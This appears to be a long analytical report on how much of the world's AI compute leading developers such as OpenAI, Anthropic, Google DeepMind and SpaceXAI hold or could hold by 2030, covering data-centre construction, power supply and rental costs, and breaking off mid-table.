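Anthropic is less likely to reach 5 GW in 2026. OpenAI's memo predicted that Anthropic would have only 3 to 4 GW, and Anthropic's spending fits that range better. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing more slowly, by 3x a year.

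Anthropic is paying high prices for some of its new compute. The Colossus deal costs $15 billion a year for the 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 and an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. Even if that part is as large as Colossus 1, Anthropic is paying about $3 per H100e-hour, roughly twice the usual price in 2025. The other $25 billion a year would rent 1.8 to 2.5 million H100e at $1.15 to $1.60 an hour. Anthropic's whole fleet in the third quarter was therefore probably between 2 and 3 million H100e, which would draw roughly 2 to 3 GW. Reaching 5 GW by December would mean roughly doubling the fleet in a few months.

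SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI could use about 1.1 million of them, after subtracting the chips rented to Anthropic. Google was due to start renting another 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, in October. Colossus 2 should reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would leave SpaceXAI with about 1.5 million. The company plans a larger expansion. Tom's Hardware projects a total of 1.44 million GPUs, which would provide over 3 million H100e if nearly all the newer ones are Blackwells, before subtracting any rented chips.

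There is no comparable evidence for DeepMind or Meta's labs. Google has said that just over half of its machine-learning compute will go to Cloud in 2026, so DeepMind's share of the company's chips may not have changed much. The table assumes that both fleets grow 2.5x, as fast as the world's operational compute.

| Developer | End of 2025 (million H100e) | End of 2026, rough estimate | Basis for 2026 |
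|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 4.3–6.4 | power forecasts and planned spending |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | about 4 | growth at the world rate |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 3–4 | spending and OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | about 2.5 | growth at the world rate |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | about 1.5 | Epoch's forecast for Colossus 2, less rented chips |

If the outside forecasts for Anthropic are right, its fleet would be about 5 to 6 million H100e instead, close to OpenAI's.

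Converting power into H100e will become harder as developers use more kinds of chips. Epoch could treat OpenAI as an all-Nvidia company in 2025. But *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 457 MW of AMD's MI455X chips from the cloud company TensorWave over six years. OpenAI has also made deals for Amazon's Trainium and for its own chip from Broadcom. Anthropic's prospectus lists Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs, but Tom's Hardware found no breakdown by chip or figure in gigawatts.

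## How large a share of world compute one developer could hold

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, depending mainly on how long chips take to install. A year earlier its share was about 7%. The table shows who used the rest, assuming chips take one quarter to install, which implies that 16 million H100e were running.

| User at the end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of world |
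|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4% |
| Google's other products and its cloud customers | 1.8 | 12% |
| Meta's recommender systems | 0.8 | 5% |
| Chinese companies | 0.8 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 6.4 | 40% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others. It should be somewhat larger, because the chips Anthropic rents from Google are counted twice, once in Anthropic's fleet and once under Google's cloud customers. The row includes smaller AI developers, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and users of AI for images, biology and robotics. It also includes Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI teams, whose compute Epoch hasn't estimated.

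Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the chips sold at just over 5%. This figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Dean tried to include both and put China's share of use at 14% at the end of 2024.

### How a share grows

A developer's share rises when its fleet grows faster than the world total:

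share next year = share this year × (developer's growth ÷ world's growth)

OpenAI's compute grew 4.5x in 2025 while the world's tripled, so OpenAI's share rose by half. Josh You of Epoch AI uses an example to show how soon such growth would reach a limit. Two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, about what OpenAI and Anthropic had, and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x. Their combined share then rises by a third each year.

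| Years from the start | Combined share | Part of that year's new compute they need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |
| 6 | 112% | 126% |

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in the fifth. The last column follows from the same growth rates:

share of new compute = share at the start of the year × (developer's growth − 1) ÷ (world's growth − 1)

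If the two developers' compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, their share of each year's new compute must be 1.5 times their share of the existing stock. By the fifth year they would need nearly all the new compute, and in the sixth they would need more than the world adds.

You concludes that the leading developers' growth must eventually fall to the growth rate of world compute, unless they can make the world total grow faster. For a developer to grow 4x a year at a constant share, world compute would also have to grow 4x a year, and spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double annually. He doesn't expect progress to stop when the developers' growth slows, because the stock of compute can keep growing for years even if spending is flat.

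The slowdown comes sooner when more developers are growing quickly. The five largest fleets together grew 4.2x in 2025, 1.4 times as fast as the world's stock. At that pace, their share of world compute would rise from 38% to more than 100% before the end of 2028.

Growth in 2026 may already be closer to the world rate. If 40 million H100e are operational at the end of the year, OpenAI would have 11 to 16% of the total and Anthropic 8 to 10%, based on rough estimates of their fleets. OpenAI's share could therefore have hardly changed or risen by half. The two companies' combined share, which was 18% at the end of 2025, would be between 18 and 26%.

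### Published estimates of the ceiling

Dean expects the largest two or three developers to each have 15 to 20% of world compute at the end of 2027. In his detailed projection, OpenAI (a stand-in for whichever company leads) has 20%, Google's frontier AI work 16%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 11%. He expects developers in China to have another 12%, and everyone outside the leading companies to have a much smaller share than they do now.

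Dean's percentages are shares of all the chips produced, including those awaiting installation. On that basis OpenAI had just under 9% at the end of 2025, almost exactly what he projected for the months around that date. For the year from April 2026 he projected 14%, but OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2026 would be only 9 to 13% of the 50 million H100e sold by then. The world total is growing faster than he forecast, so OpenAI's share could be lower than he projected even if it gets as much compute as he expected.

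The same thing could happen in 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. Twelve gigawatts would support about 14 million H100e if all the chips were GB300s, or about 20 million if half the power went to Rubins. That is close to the 15 to 20 million H100e Dean expects for a leading developer. But if chipmakers have sold 120 million H100e by then, that range would be only 11 to 17% of the total.

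His projection for xAI looks much too high. SpaceXAI used about 4% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, and the estimates for 2026 put its share at about the same level.

Epoch AI's 2024 study of AI scaling assumed a much wider range, 10 to 40%. Its example was Meta, which reportedly bought a quarter of the H100s shipped to major companies in 2023. This is weak evidence for a developer's share of all compute, because it covers one type of chip and one group of buyers, and Meta used many of its GPUs for recommender systems. By the end of 2025, Meta owned only about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

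Elsewhere in the same study, Epoch assumed that one developer could get at most about 20% of chip production, and guessed that the largest company would have 33% of the power available to AI data centres. A company can have a third of the power without its AI lab having a third of the compute, so the 40% figure is better read as an upper bound on what one company could own than as a forecast of what one developer will use.

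### Revenue, contracts and mergers

Rapid revenue growth is the main reason to expect OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares to rise. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80x, when Anthropic had planned for 10x. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that he blamed this growth for the company's difficulties in finding enough compute. A developer that is growing this fast and is short of compute has the money and a strong reason to outbid other users.

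Long contracts help a developer keep its compute. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* lists Anthropic's commitments, including $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, $30 billion with Microsoft and $50 billion for data centres built with Fluidstack. But rivals sign long contracts too. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031 and to pay Google $10 billion over six years. OpenAI and Anthropic can't use compute that another company has reserved until 2031 unless they pay that company to give it up.

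Mergers can raise a developer's share of compute at once, but neither of two recent deals combined two large computing fleets. SpaceX acquired xAI in January 2026 and obtained an option to buy Cursor, a coding start-up, for $60 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). It has since bought Cursor, whose staff develop models with SpaceXAI. The first deal gave xAI access to SpaceX's money, and the second brought in customers and engineers.

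A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would have created a developer with 18% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. Antitrust authorities would almost certainly examine such a deal, since the two compete for the same customers. They would have less reason to object if one company reached the same share by ordering more chips.

### Rivals and suppliers

OpenAI had the largest estimated fleet at the end of 2025, but only 28% of the compute the five developers used. If the five took 80% of the world's compute and kept the same proportions, OpenAI would have 23% of the world's compute. If they divided that 80% equally, each would have 16%. For one developer to reach 40%, frontier AI would have to displace other uses of chips, and the developer would have to pull far ahead of its rivals. At least two of those rivals belong to companies that can pay for large fleets with money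 from other businesses.

Most of the chips also belong to companies that have their own uses for them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A developer that rented only from these five would need more than half of their compute to reach 40% of the world total. All of them except Oracle develop large AI models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that they also use their chips for advertising, search and other products, but Epoch doesn't know whether these uses take more compute than their labs or cloud customers do.

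OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid some of this competition by owning chips, though they would still have to compete to buy them. Both are reportedly interested, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

Cloud companies have reasons to avoid depending on one customer, which might demand lower prices or run out of money. CoreWeave's largest customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of its revenue in 2025 but 45% in the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI probably provided another 20%, according to Epoch AI. Chipmakers face a similar risk. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company", very likely OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through purchases of cloud services. Nvidia has been selling more to smaller cloud companies and industrial firms, which can reduce that dependence.

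US export rules can both raise and lower the share of world compute that an American developer could hold. By limiting what Chinese companies can buy, they leave more of Nvidia's output for American developers. But they have also encouraged China to use its own chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new computing power there. American developers are unlikely to use Huawei's chips, so as its production grows, a larger part of the world total will be unavailable to them. If the United States allows more exports to China, some of Nvidia's output will go there, leaving less for American developers.

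### How Colossus 1 changed hands

Compute can also move between developers without anyone making a new chip. On 6 May 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e. Anthropic said this gave it more than 300 MW of new capacity, and the companies expected it to be available within the month. SpaceX had already moved its training work to the newer Colossus 2, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

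The transfer moved about 1% of the world's operational compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. This was about a fifth of the compute at the two Colossus sites, and the equivalent of nearly a quarter of Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic planned to use the machines to serve its paying subscribers, and Anthropic raised its usage limits the same day.

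Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Grok is SpaceXAI's model, and Mollick argued that a company trying to stay at the frontier doesn't give up compute. SpaceX described the deal in its stock-market prospectus as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". If the machines really were idle, the deal reduced the compute SpaceXAI was using for research by less than it reduced the company's total fleet.

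Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic is due to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which would total nearly $45 billion. But either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX could then take the machines back for its own models or offer them to a higher bidder.

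SpaceX has since found other tenants. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for its 110,000 GPUs, and Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, agreed to pay $150 million a month, according to Epoch AI. If Google is getting Blackwells, it is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour, around three times the typical price of long contracts in August 2025. A developer can raise its share in a few months by renting like this, but it has to pay far more than it would for capacity ordered in advance and find someone willing to give up chips.

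### Could Google reach a high share by reallocating its chips?

Google could move far more compute to its AI lab, DeepMind, than Anthropic got from SpaceX, and it wouldn't need another company's agreement for most of it. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of all AI compute sold and about 21% of what was running. The table shows what would have happened if Google had given DeepMind more of its running chips.

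| Compute given to DeepMind | Part of Google's running compute | DeepMind's fleet (million H100e) | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated use at the end of 2025 | 46% | 1.6 | 10% |
| Everything outside Google Cloud, plus its existing part of Cloud | 68% | 2.3 | 14% |
| All of Cloud, plus its existing part of the rest | 79% | 2.7 | 17% |
| 90% of all Google's compute | 90% | 3.1 | 19% |
| All of it | 100% | 3.4 | 21% |

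The second row would leave Google with no AI chips for advertising, search or maps outside DeepMind's own work. The third would require it to stop renting chips to customers, including Anthropic, which has signed contracts for them. Google could let those contracts expire, but it would lose cloud revenue and might help its competitors, because the customers would rent chips elsewhere.

Dean assumes that Google will devote 90% of its compute to frontier AI by the end of 2027, up from about 30% at the end of 2024. There is little sign of this shift so far. Just over half of Google's compute is still going to Cloud in 2026. Even if DeepMind kept its existing part of Cloud's compute and got everything outside Cloud, it would have only about two thirds of Google's total. Google's decision to rent GPUs from SpaceX also suggests it has few chips to spare.

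If AI research became much more valuable than advertising or cloud rentals, Google might accept these losses. DeepMind's share could then double within a year or two. Google could make that gain only once, so to go much beyond 20 or 25%, it would have to buy a larger share of the world's new chips than it does now.

For 2030, 10 to 25% seems a reasonable range for the developer with the most compute. OpenAI would stay near the bottom of that range if its rivals and the rest of the world kept pace. For OpenAI to rise from 11% to 25% by the end of 2030, its fleet would have to grow 18% faster than the world's each year (for example, 2.36x a year if the world total doubles annually). To reach 40%, it would have to grow about 30% faster each year for five years. On that path, if the world's compute doubled in 2030, OpenAI would need about half of the compute added that year.

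## Data centres and power: how fast capacity comes online

A developer can use its share of the world's chips only if it has buildings to put them in and electricity to run them. OpenAI wants 30 GW of computing capacity by 2030, nearly 16 times what it had at the end of 2025. New York State's peak electricity demand is about 31 GW, according to Epoch AI. Reaching such a target depends on how long data centres take to build and how many of the announced ones open.

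### From contract to running chips

A project begins when a developer, or a cloud company that will rent to it, secures land, permits and a source of power. The location depends largely on where power is available. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, so a site doesn't have to be near its users. Companies are planning many of the largest American sites in the Midwest and the South, where natural gas is plentiful and there is less bureaucracy.

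Getting a grid connection can take longer than building the data centre. In 2024, developers could often get power within two or three years, but grid power now takes four to seven years in many of the main AI markets, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*. These figures come from an investment newsletter, so they are only a rough guide. The newsletter also cites a regulatory filing showing that the data-centre company QTS paid $55.1 million to bring one project forward by four months.

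Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines. OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, was designed to start on gas and connect to the grid later.

Once building starts, satellite images can show its progress. Epoch AI records when a company clears the land, when the first chips run and when the whole facility reaches 1 GW. It assumes that the first chips run 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then, Epoch uses a later date. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, and that many should reach full capacity within two years.

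A company that takes two years to build a site has to start by the end of 2028 to finish by the end of 2030. Grid connections take longer. If Ambition Capital's range is right, a company that applies at the end of 2026 will get its power between the end of 2030 and 2033. Most capacity that opens by 2030 will therefore need either an existing place in the grid queue or its own power plant.

### The example of Colossus 2

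SpaceXAI's second Memphis site shows how quickly a determined company can bring data-centre capacity online. The dates and quantities come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and its data on the largest sites.

| Date | Running compute (H100e) |
|---|---|
| End of February 2025 | none |
| October 2025 | 280,000 |
| April 2026 | 560,000 |
| August 2026 | 1.1 million, on 946 MW of IT power |
| Early 2027 (projected) | 1.8 million, on 1,531 MW |

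xAI's Colossus 2 went from nothing to more than a million H100e in under 18 months, but Musk had promised more. On 17 January 2026 he announced that the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" was operational and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch expects the site to reach 1.5 GW of IT power nine to eleven months after Musk's April date.

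To get power quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, citing an analysis by SemiAnalysis, reports that the site has 89 turbines totalling about 2.5 GW. Emissions rules will eventually limit the site's own generation to about 1.24 GW, but an agreement with Mississippi lets it run the extra turbines until July 2027. The grid should eventually supply another 1.2 GW, which would still leave the site about 300 MW short. SpaceX has 1,377 large Tesla batteries there to help cover the gap.

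### What the developers are aiming for

| Company | Recent capacity | Target for 2027 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW (end of 2025) | "low double-digit" GW | 30 GW |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW (end of 2025) | 7–8 GW, by OpenAI's estimate | – |
| SpaceX | 1.4 GW (August 2026) | 13 GW | 50 million H100e |

OpenAI's figures, and its estimates for Anthropic, come from the April 2026 memo to investors that Quartz describes. To reach 30 GW by the end of 2030, OpenAI would have to increase its capacity 1.74-fold each year from 2025. That is much slower growth than in 2024 and 2025, when its capacity roughly tripled each year, but it would have to add far more capacity each year. It added 1.3 GW in 2025. If it reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027, it will need to add 6 GW a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach 30 GW.

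Six gigawatts is more than half of the roughly 11 GW of data-centre capacity of all kinds that the United States added in 2025, according to the data vendor SynMax. The 28 GW that OpenAI wants to add in five years is more than all the data-centre capacity recently under construction worldwide, which *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, a BloombergNEF report (Arnold, 2026), puts at just over 23 GW. But the amount under construction can grow, and a project that will open in 2030 doesn't have to be under construction yet.

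OpenAI had found sites or suppliers for much of the 30 GW by April. According to the memo, the company had already identified over 8 GW, and a source told taekim that it had "line of sight" on another 14 GW. OpenAI has since announced a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia and leased a much larger one in Ohio. The 14 GW may include some of that capacity.

The memo's range for Anthropic may be too low, since it comes from a rival and Anthropic has signed large contracts. GMT8 Press reports that one gives it around 3.5 GW through Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to 2 GW of AMD's GPUs. The companies hope to have these running in 2027, but hadn't chosen the data centres when they announced the deal. If Anthropic had 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and received all of this during 2027, it would have 8.5 to 9.5 GW. Deliveries will probably continue beyond 2027, though,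 so 7 to 8 GW remains plausible.

SpaceX has the steepest target. It now aims for 13 GW by the end of 2027, up from the 10 GW goal Musk gave in August. SemiAnalysis considers the new goal achievable, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. SemiAnalysis has identified more than 9 GW across SpaceX's sites, but only 3.6 GW of that is under construction. SpaceXAI's own fleet would be smaller than SpaceX's total because SpaceX rents out part of its capacity.

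The three companies' 2027 targets add up to more than 30 GW. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected all AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The targets' total counts the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX twice, and some of the capacity will be abroad. Still, the three companies can't all meet their targets unless the United States builds considerably faster than Epoch expected, because Google, Meta and Microsoft need power as well.

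The Information cites projections by banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs that the United States will have 100 GW or more of AI capacity by 2030. OpenAI's 30 GW would be 30% of 100 GW. The world would need at least 120 GW of AI capacity for OpenAI to stay within a quarter of the total.

### The 10 GW that OpenAI "hit" early

The 10 GW that OpenAI announced on 29 April 2026 was contracted capacity. OpenAI had originally planned to reach that amount by 2029. Its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the goal as "securing" 10 GW, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that OpenAI had signed contracts for that amount.

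The speed of the final increase also shows that OpenAI was counting contracts. On 22 April the company wrote on X that it had identified "over 8GW" of the 10 GW, in a post quoted by UDN's *目標相當宏大 OpenAI擬在2030年算力增至30GW* (2026), and a week later it had more than 10 GW. Data centres can't be built fast enough to add about 2 GW in a week, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's recent contracts included 2 GW from Amazon.

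OpenAI had far less running, with 1.9 GW worldwide at the end of 2025. Most of its Stargate sites, the data centres it is developing with partners such as Oracle and SoftBank, were still empty in the spring. Of the seven US Stargate sites that Epoch AI tracks, only Abilene had any chips running when OpenAI made its announcement. It had about 250,000 H100e, which would draw roughly 0.2 GW. OpenAI got most of its compute from other sites, many of them Microsoft's.

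In September 2025 Stargate had reached nearly 7 GW, and OpenAI (2025) expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of that year. It secured the full amount years ahead of the original deadline but about four months after the newer one.

Contracted capacity can take years to come online. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on the 10 GW Ohio campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The first 800 MW should open in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032. If capacity rises evenly between those dates, a little over 5 GW would be running at the end of 2030, and the rest would come too late to help OpenAI meet its target.

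One of OpenAI's short-term forecasts was also too high. During 2025 the company expected to end the year with about 2.4 GW, according to a person who spoke to The Information. It later reported 1.9 GW, about a fifth less. One miss doesn't establish a pattern, but the forecast covered only the rest of that year, and most of the sites must already have been under construction when it was made.

### Converting 30 GW into compute

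The computing power that 30 GW can support depends on the type of chip. The mix of Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 provided about 945,000 H100e per gigawatt of IT power, and a fleet of GB200s would provide 1.21 million.

For Rubin, the estimate has to combine two rough figures. The chip's 8-bit speed makes it worth 8.8 H100e, and Tom's Hardware's estimate for SpaceX's expansion implied 3.6 to 4.1 kW per GPU:

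8.8 H100e ÷ 3.6 to 4.1 kW = 2.1 to 2.4 million H100e per GW

Epoch AI projects a similar ratio for Hyperion, a Meta campus in Louisiana that should be complete in 2028. The campus would have 3.7 million H100e on 1,632 MW of IT power, or about 2.3 million per gigawatt. If the Tom's Hardware figure includes power for cooling, Rubin's efficiency would be higher than this.

The result also depends on whether the 30 GW includes cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that a facility's peak power is about 1.2 times its IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere.

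| Chips | 30 GW of IT power | 30 GW including overhead of 1.2x | 30 GW including overhead of 1.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia mix at the end of 2025 | 28 million H100e | 24 million | 20 million |
| All GB200s | 36 million | 30 million | 26 million |
| Rubin or similar, at 2.3 million per GW | 68 million | 57 million | 49 million |

OpenAI's fleet in 2030 will contain several generations of chips. If it keeps its 2025 chips, fills its sites with GB300s until it reaches 5.5 GW at the end of 2026, and then adds only chips as efficient as Rubin, it would have about 60 million H100e at 30 GW. If the 30 GW includes overhead, the total would be between 44 and 51 million.

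OpenAI's past figures probably refer to IT power, but it is less certain that its 30 GW target does. The company describes the Ohio site by its power supply, "at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure", which must also run the cooling. If OpenAI counts the full supply of such sites in its total, the target will include less than 30 GW of IT power.

The estimate could also be too low, because chips sold in 2029 and 2030 will probably be more efficient than Rubin. If OpenAI falls short of its target and has only 20 GW of IT power, the same calculation still gives about 39 million H100e.

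### The largest clusters

A fleet of this size would be many times larger than any single cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., April 2025) examined more than 500 systems built since 2019 and found that the leading systems' power needs doubled each year while their computing power grew 2.5x. If these trends continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study. Colossus 1 had the computing power of about 200,000 H100 chips in early 2025, and five years of 2.5x annual growth would bring that to about 20 million.

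Growth has been faster since Colossus 1 opened in 2024. The record for compute at a single site has grown 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months, and the record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. The compute trend is based on only ten record-holding observations. When Epoch varied the data to allow for errors in size and date, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

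These were the three largest sites by power in November 2026:

| Site | Main users | IT power | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.8 million H100e |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 1.1 million H100e |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.0 million H100e |

New Carlisle has the most power but the least compute of the three because it runs Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. All the figures are estimates. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

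The 3.3x trend can't last until 2030. It would put about 240 million H100e at a single site by the end of that year, over half of the world's stock if shipments grow 1.5x a year after 2026. Current building plans imply slower growth in power. The largest site that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. The power record would then grow about 1.7x a year from November 2026, compared with 2.3x since 2024. In compute, Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Several sites with 2 to 4 million H100e should then open within a few months, returning the compute record to its trend.

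The Ohio campus could set a much higher record of around 9 million H100e at the end of 2030, assuming 5 GW of total power and chips like Rubin. Pilz and colleagues' 9 GW system would therefore need a larger campus, a faster schedule or several sites working together.

A developer with 50 million H100e would need more than 13 sites the size of Hyperion, or five or six the size of Ohio in 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic already spread their compute across multiple sites. At the end of 2025, Abilene had only about 14% of OpenAI's compute, and New Carlisle about 40% of Anthropic's. The world's compute is even more dispersed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, which together held an estimated 44% of the total.

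The main reason to use many sites is that local power is limited. Thirty gigawatts is only about 5% of American generating capacity, but no single region has that much to spare. Even the 3.3 GW that Epoch estimated in 2025 for the completed Fairwater campus would be hard to deliver to a small area. A developer with many sites can use whatever surplus power each region has, and a delay at one site doesn't hold up the others.

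Concentrating capacity at one large site also has advantages, because a company needs only one set of approvals and a training run within one data centre has fewer network links that can fail. In late 2025 Epoch expected most training to stay at single sites for the next two years, because the largest data centres were growing fast enough. Developers have connected several campuses for one training run, but so far only for runs smaller than the largest ones. Serving users and running thousands of separate experiments are much easier to divide between sites, so a dispersed fleet loses little value for that work.

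A data-centre site isn't always used as a single cluster. Its owner may divide it among customers, as SpaceX does at Colossus 2, or run many smaller jobs on it even if all the machines share a network.

### What slows construction

Many projects open late or never open. In April 2026 Tangermann cited reports by Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron that roughly half the data centres due to open in the United States faced delays or cancellation, which he blamed on shortages of electrical components and rising costs. The figure counts delays and cancellations together, but a delayed site can still open well before 2030. If OpenAI is adding 6 GW a year by 2030, a one-year delay across all its projects would leave it with 6 GW less at the end of that year, or about 14 million H100e with Rubin-class chips.

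According to The Decoder, by the time OpenAI announced the 10 GW, it had decided against expanding its Stargate data centre in Texas, paused a British project because energy was too expensive and dropped a site in Norway.

A cancellation by one developer doesn't always reduce the world's compute. Epoch's data lists Microsoft as the owner and user of an expansion next to the Abilene site. The expansion should have 1.5 million H100e by November 2027. If OpenAI turned down this expansion, the chips will still run and only OpenAI's share will be smaller.

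Local opposition is another risk, and OpenAI is spending money and effort to reduce it. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company offered commitments to residents near its planned Georgia campus to avoid the resistance that other projects have met. By November, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026) reports, the company wanted to use that name to make its data centres more popular. A developer with a dozen sites can withstand losing one of these disputes, but it also needs approval in many more places.

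Permits also limit the use of backup generators as a stopgap. Most data centres have diesel generators, which could in principle power a site while it waits for a grid connection. But under the US Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year needs a major permit, and a gigawatt of diesel generators could pass that limit within hours.

### Faster building and on-site power

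SpaceX has built data centres much faster than usual. Its first cluster at Colossus 1 took 122 days, although the company had heard it would need two years. Asianet Newsable reports that MiniHard, a later addition to the Colossus 2 complex, took about five months, compared with 8 to 12 months for most companies. SpaceX hopes to finish another building nearby in four months. Tesla may be helping by making electrical, cooling and plumbing equipment in ready-made modules.

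These times apply to individual buildings, and a finished building may still lack chips or power. SpaceX often starts construction before it has decided how to power the site, according to SemiAnalysis. That saves time if turbines arrive soon afterwards, but can leave expensive buildings empty if they don't. Colossus 2 has avoided this so far by using temporary turbines, which depends on regulators continuing to allow them.

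Other developers are planning permanent power plants. SB Energy, the SoftBank company that will own the Ohio campus, intends to build a $33 billion plant for it. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that the largest proposals from the first half of 2026 would run entirely off the grid, while a growing number of others combine grid and on-site power. Running off the grid avoids the wait for a connection, but delivery times for the turbines and other equipment the plants need have also been getting longer.

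A data centre can also get a connection sooner by agreeing to use less power when demand peaks. Epoch describes arrangements in which a site cuts its consumption sharply for 1 to 5% of the time in return for power that the utility couldn't otherwise offer. Even if the site shut down completely during those hours, it would lose at most 5% of its yearly computing time, far less than it would lose by waiting another year for the grid.

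## What a fleet of tens of millions would cost

A developer renting at $2 an hour would pay $17,520 a year for each H100e, or $350 billion for 20 million and $876 billion for 50 million. If price-performance improves by 1.3x a year for five years and cloud companies pass on the whole gain, the hourly price falls to about 54 cents and the annual bills fall to $94 billion and $236 billion.

These lower figures assume that the developer pays 2030 prices for every chip, but a contract signed in 2027 usually keeps its 2027 price for years. Suppose a developer grows at a steady rate from 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, OpenAI's estimated fleet, to 50 million at the end of 2030. If each year's additions keep their original price, the average price is about 40% above the newest one, and the bill is $330 billion. For 20 million H100e, the bill is about $150 billion. The average price is higher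 in this case because the fleet grows more slowly, so a larger share of it is on old contracts.

### Rental prices in 2026

Two dollars was a reasonable price for 2025, when OpenAI was probably paying about $1.70. Rents have since risen. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two H100 prices for mid-October, one from transactions and one from 36 advertisements. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied prices for Blackwell chips in late November.

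| Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Price per H100e-hour | 50 million H100e for a year |
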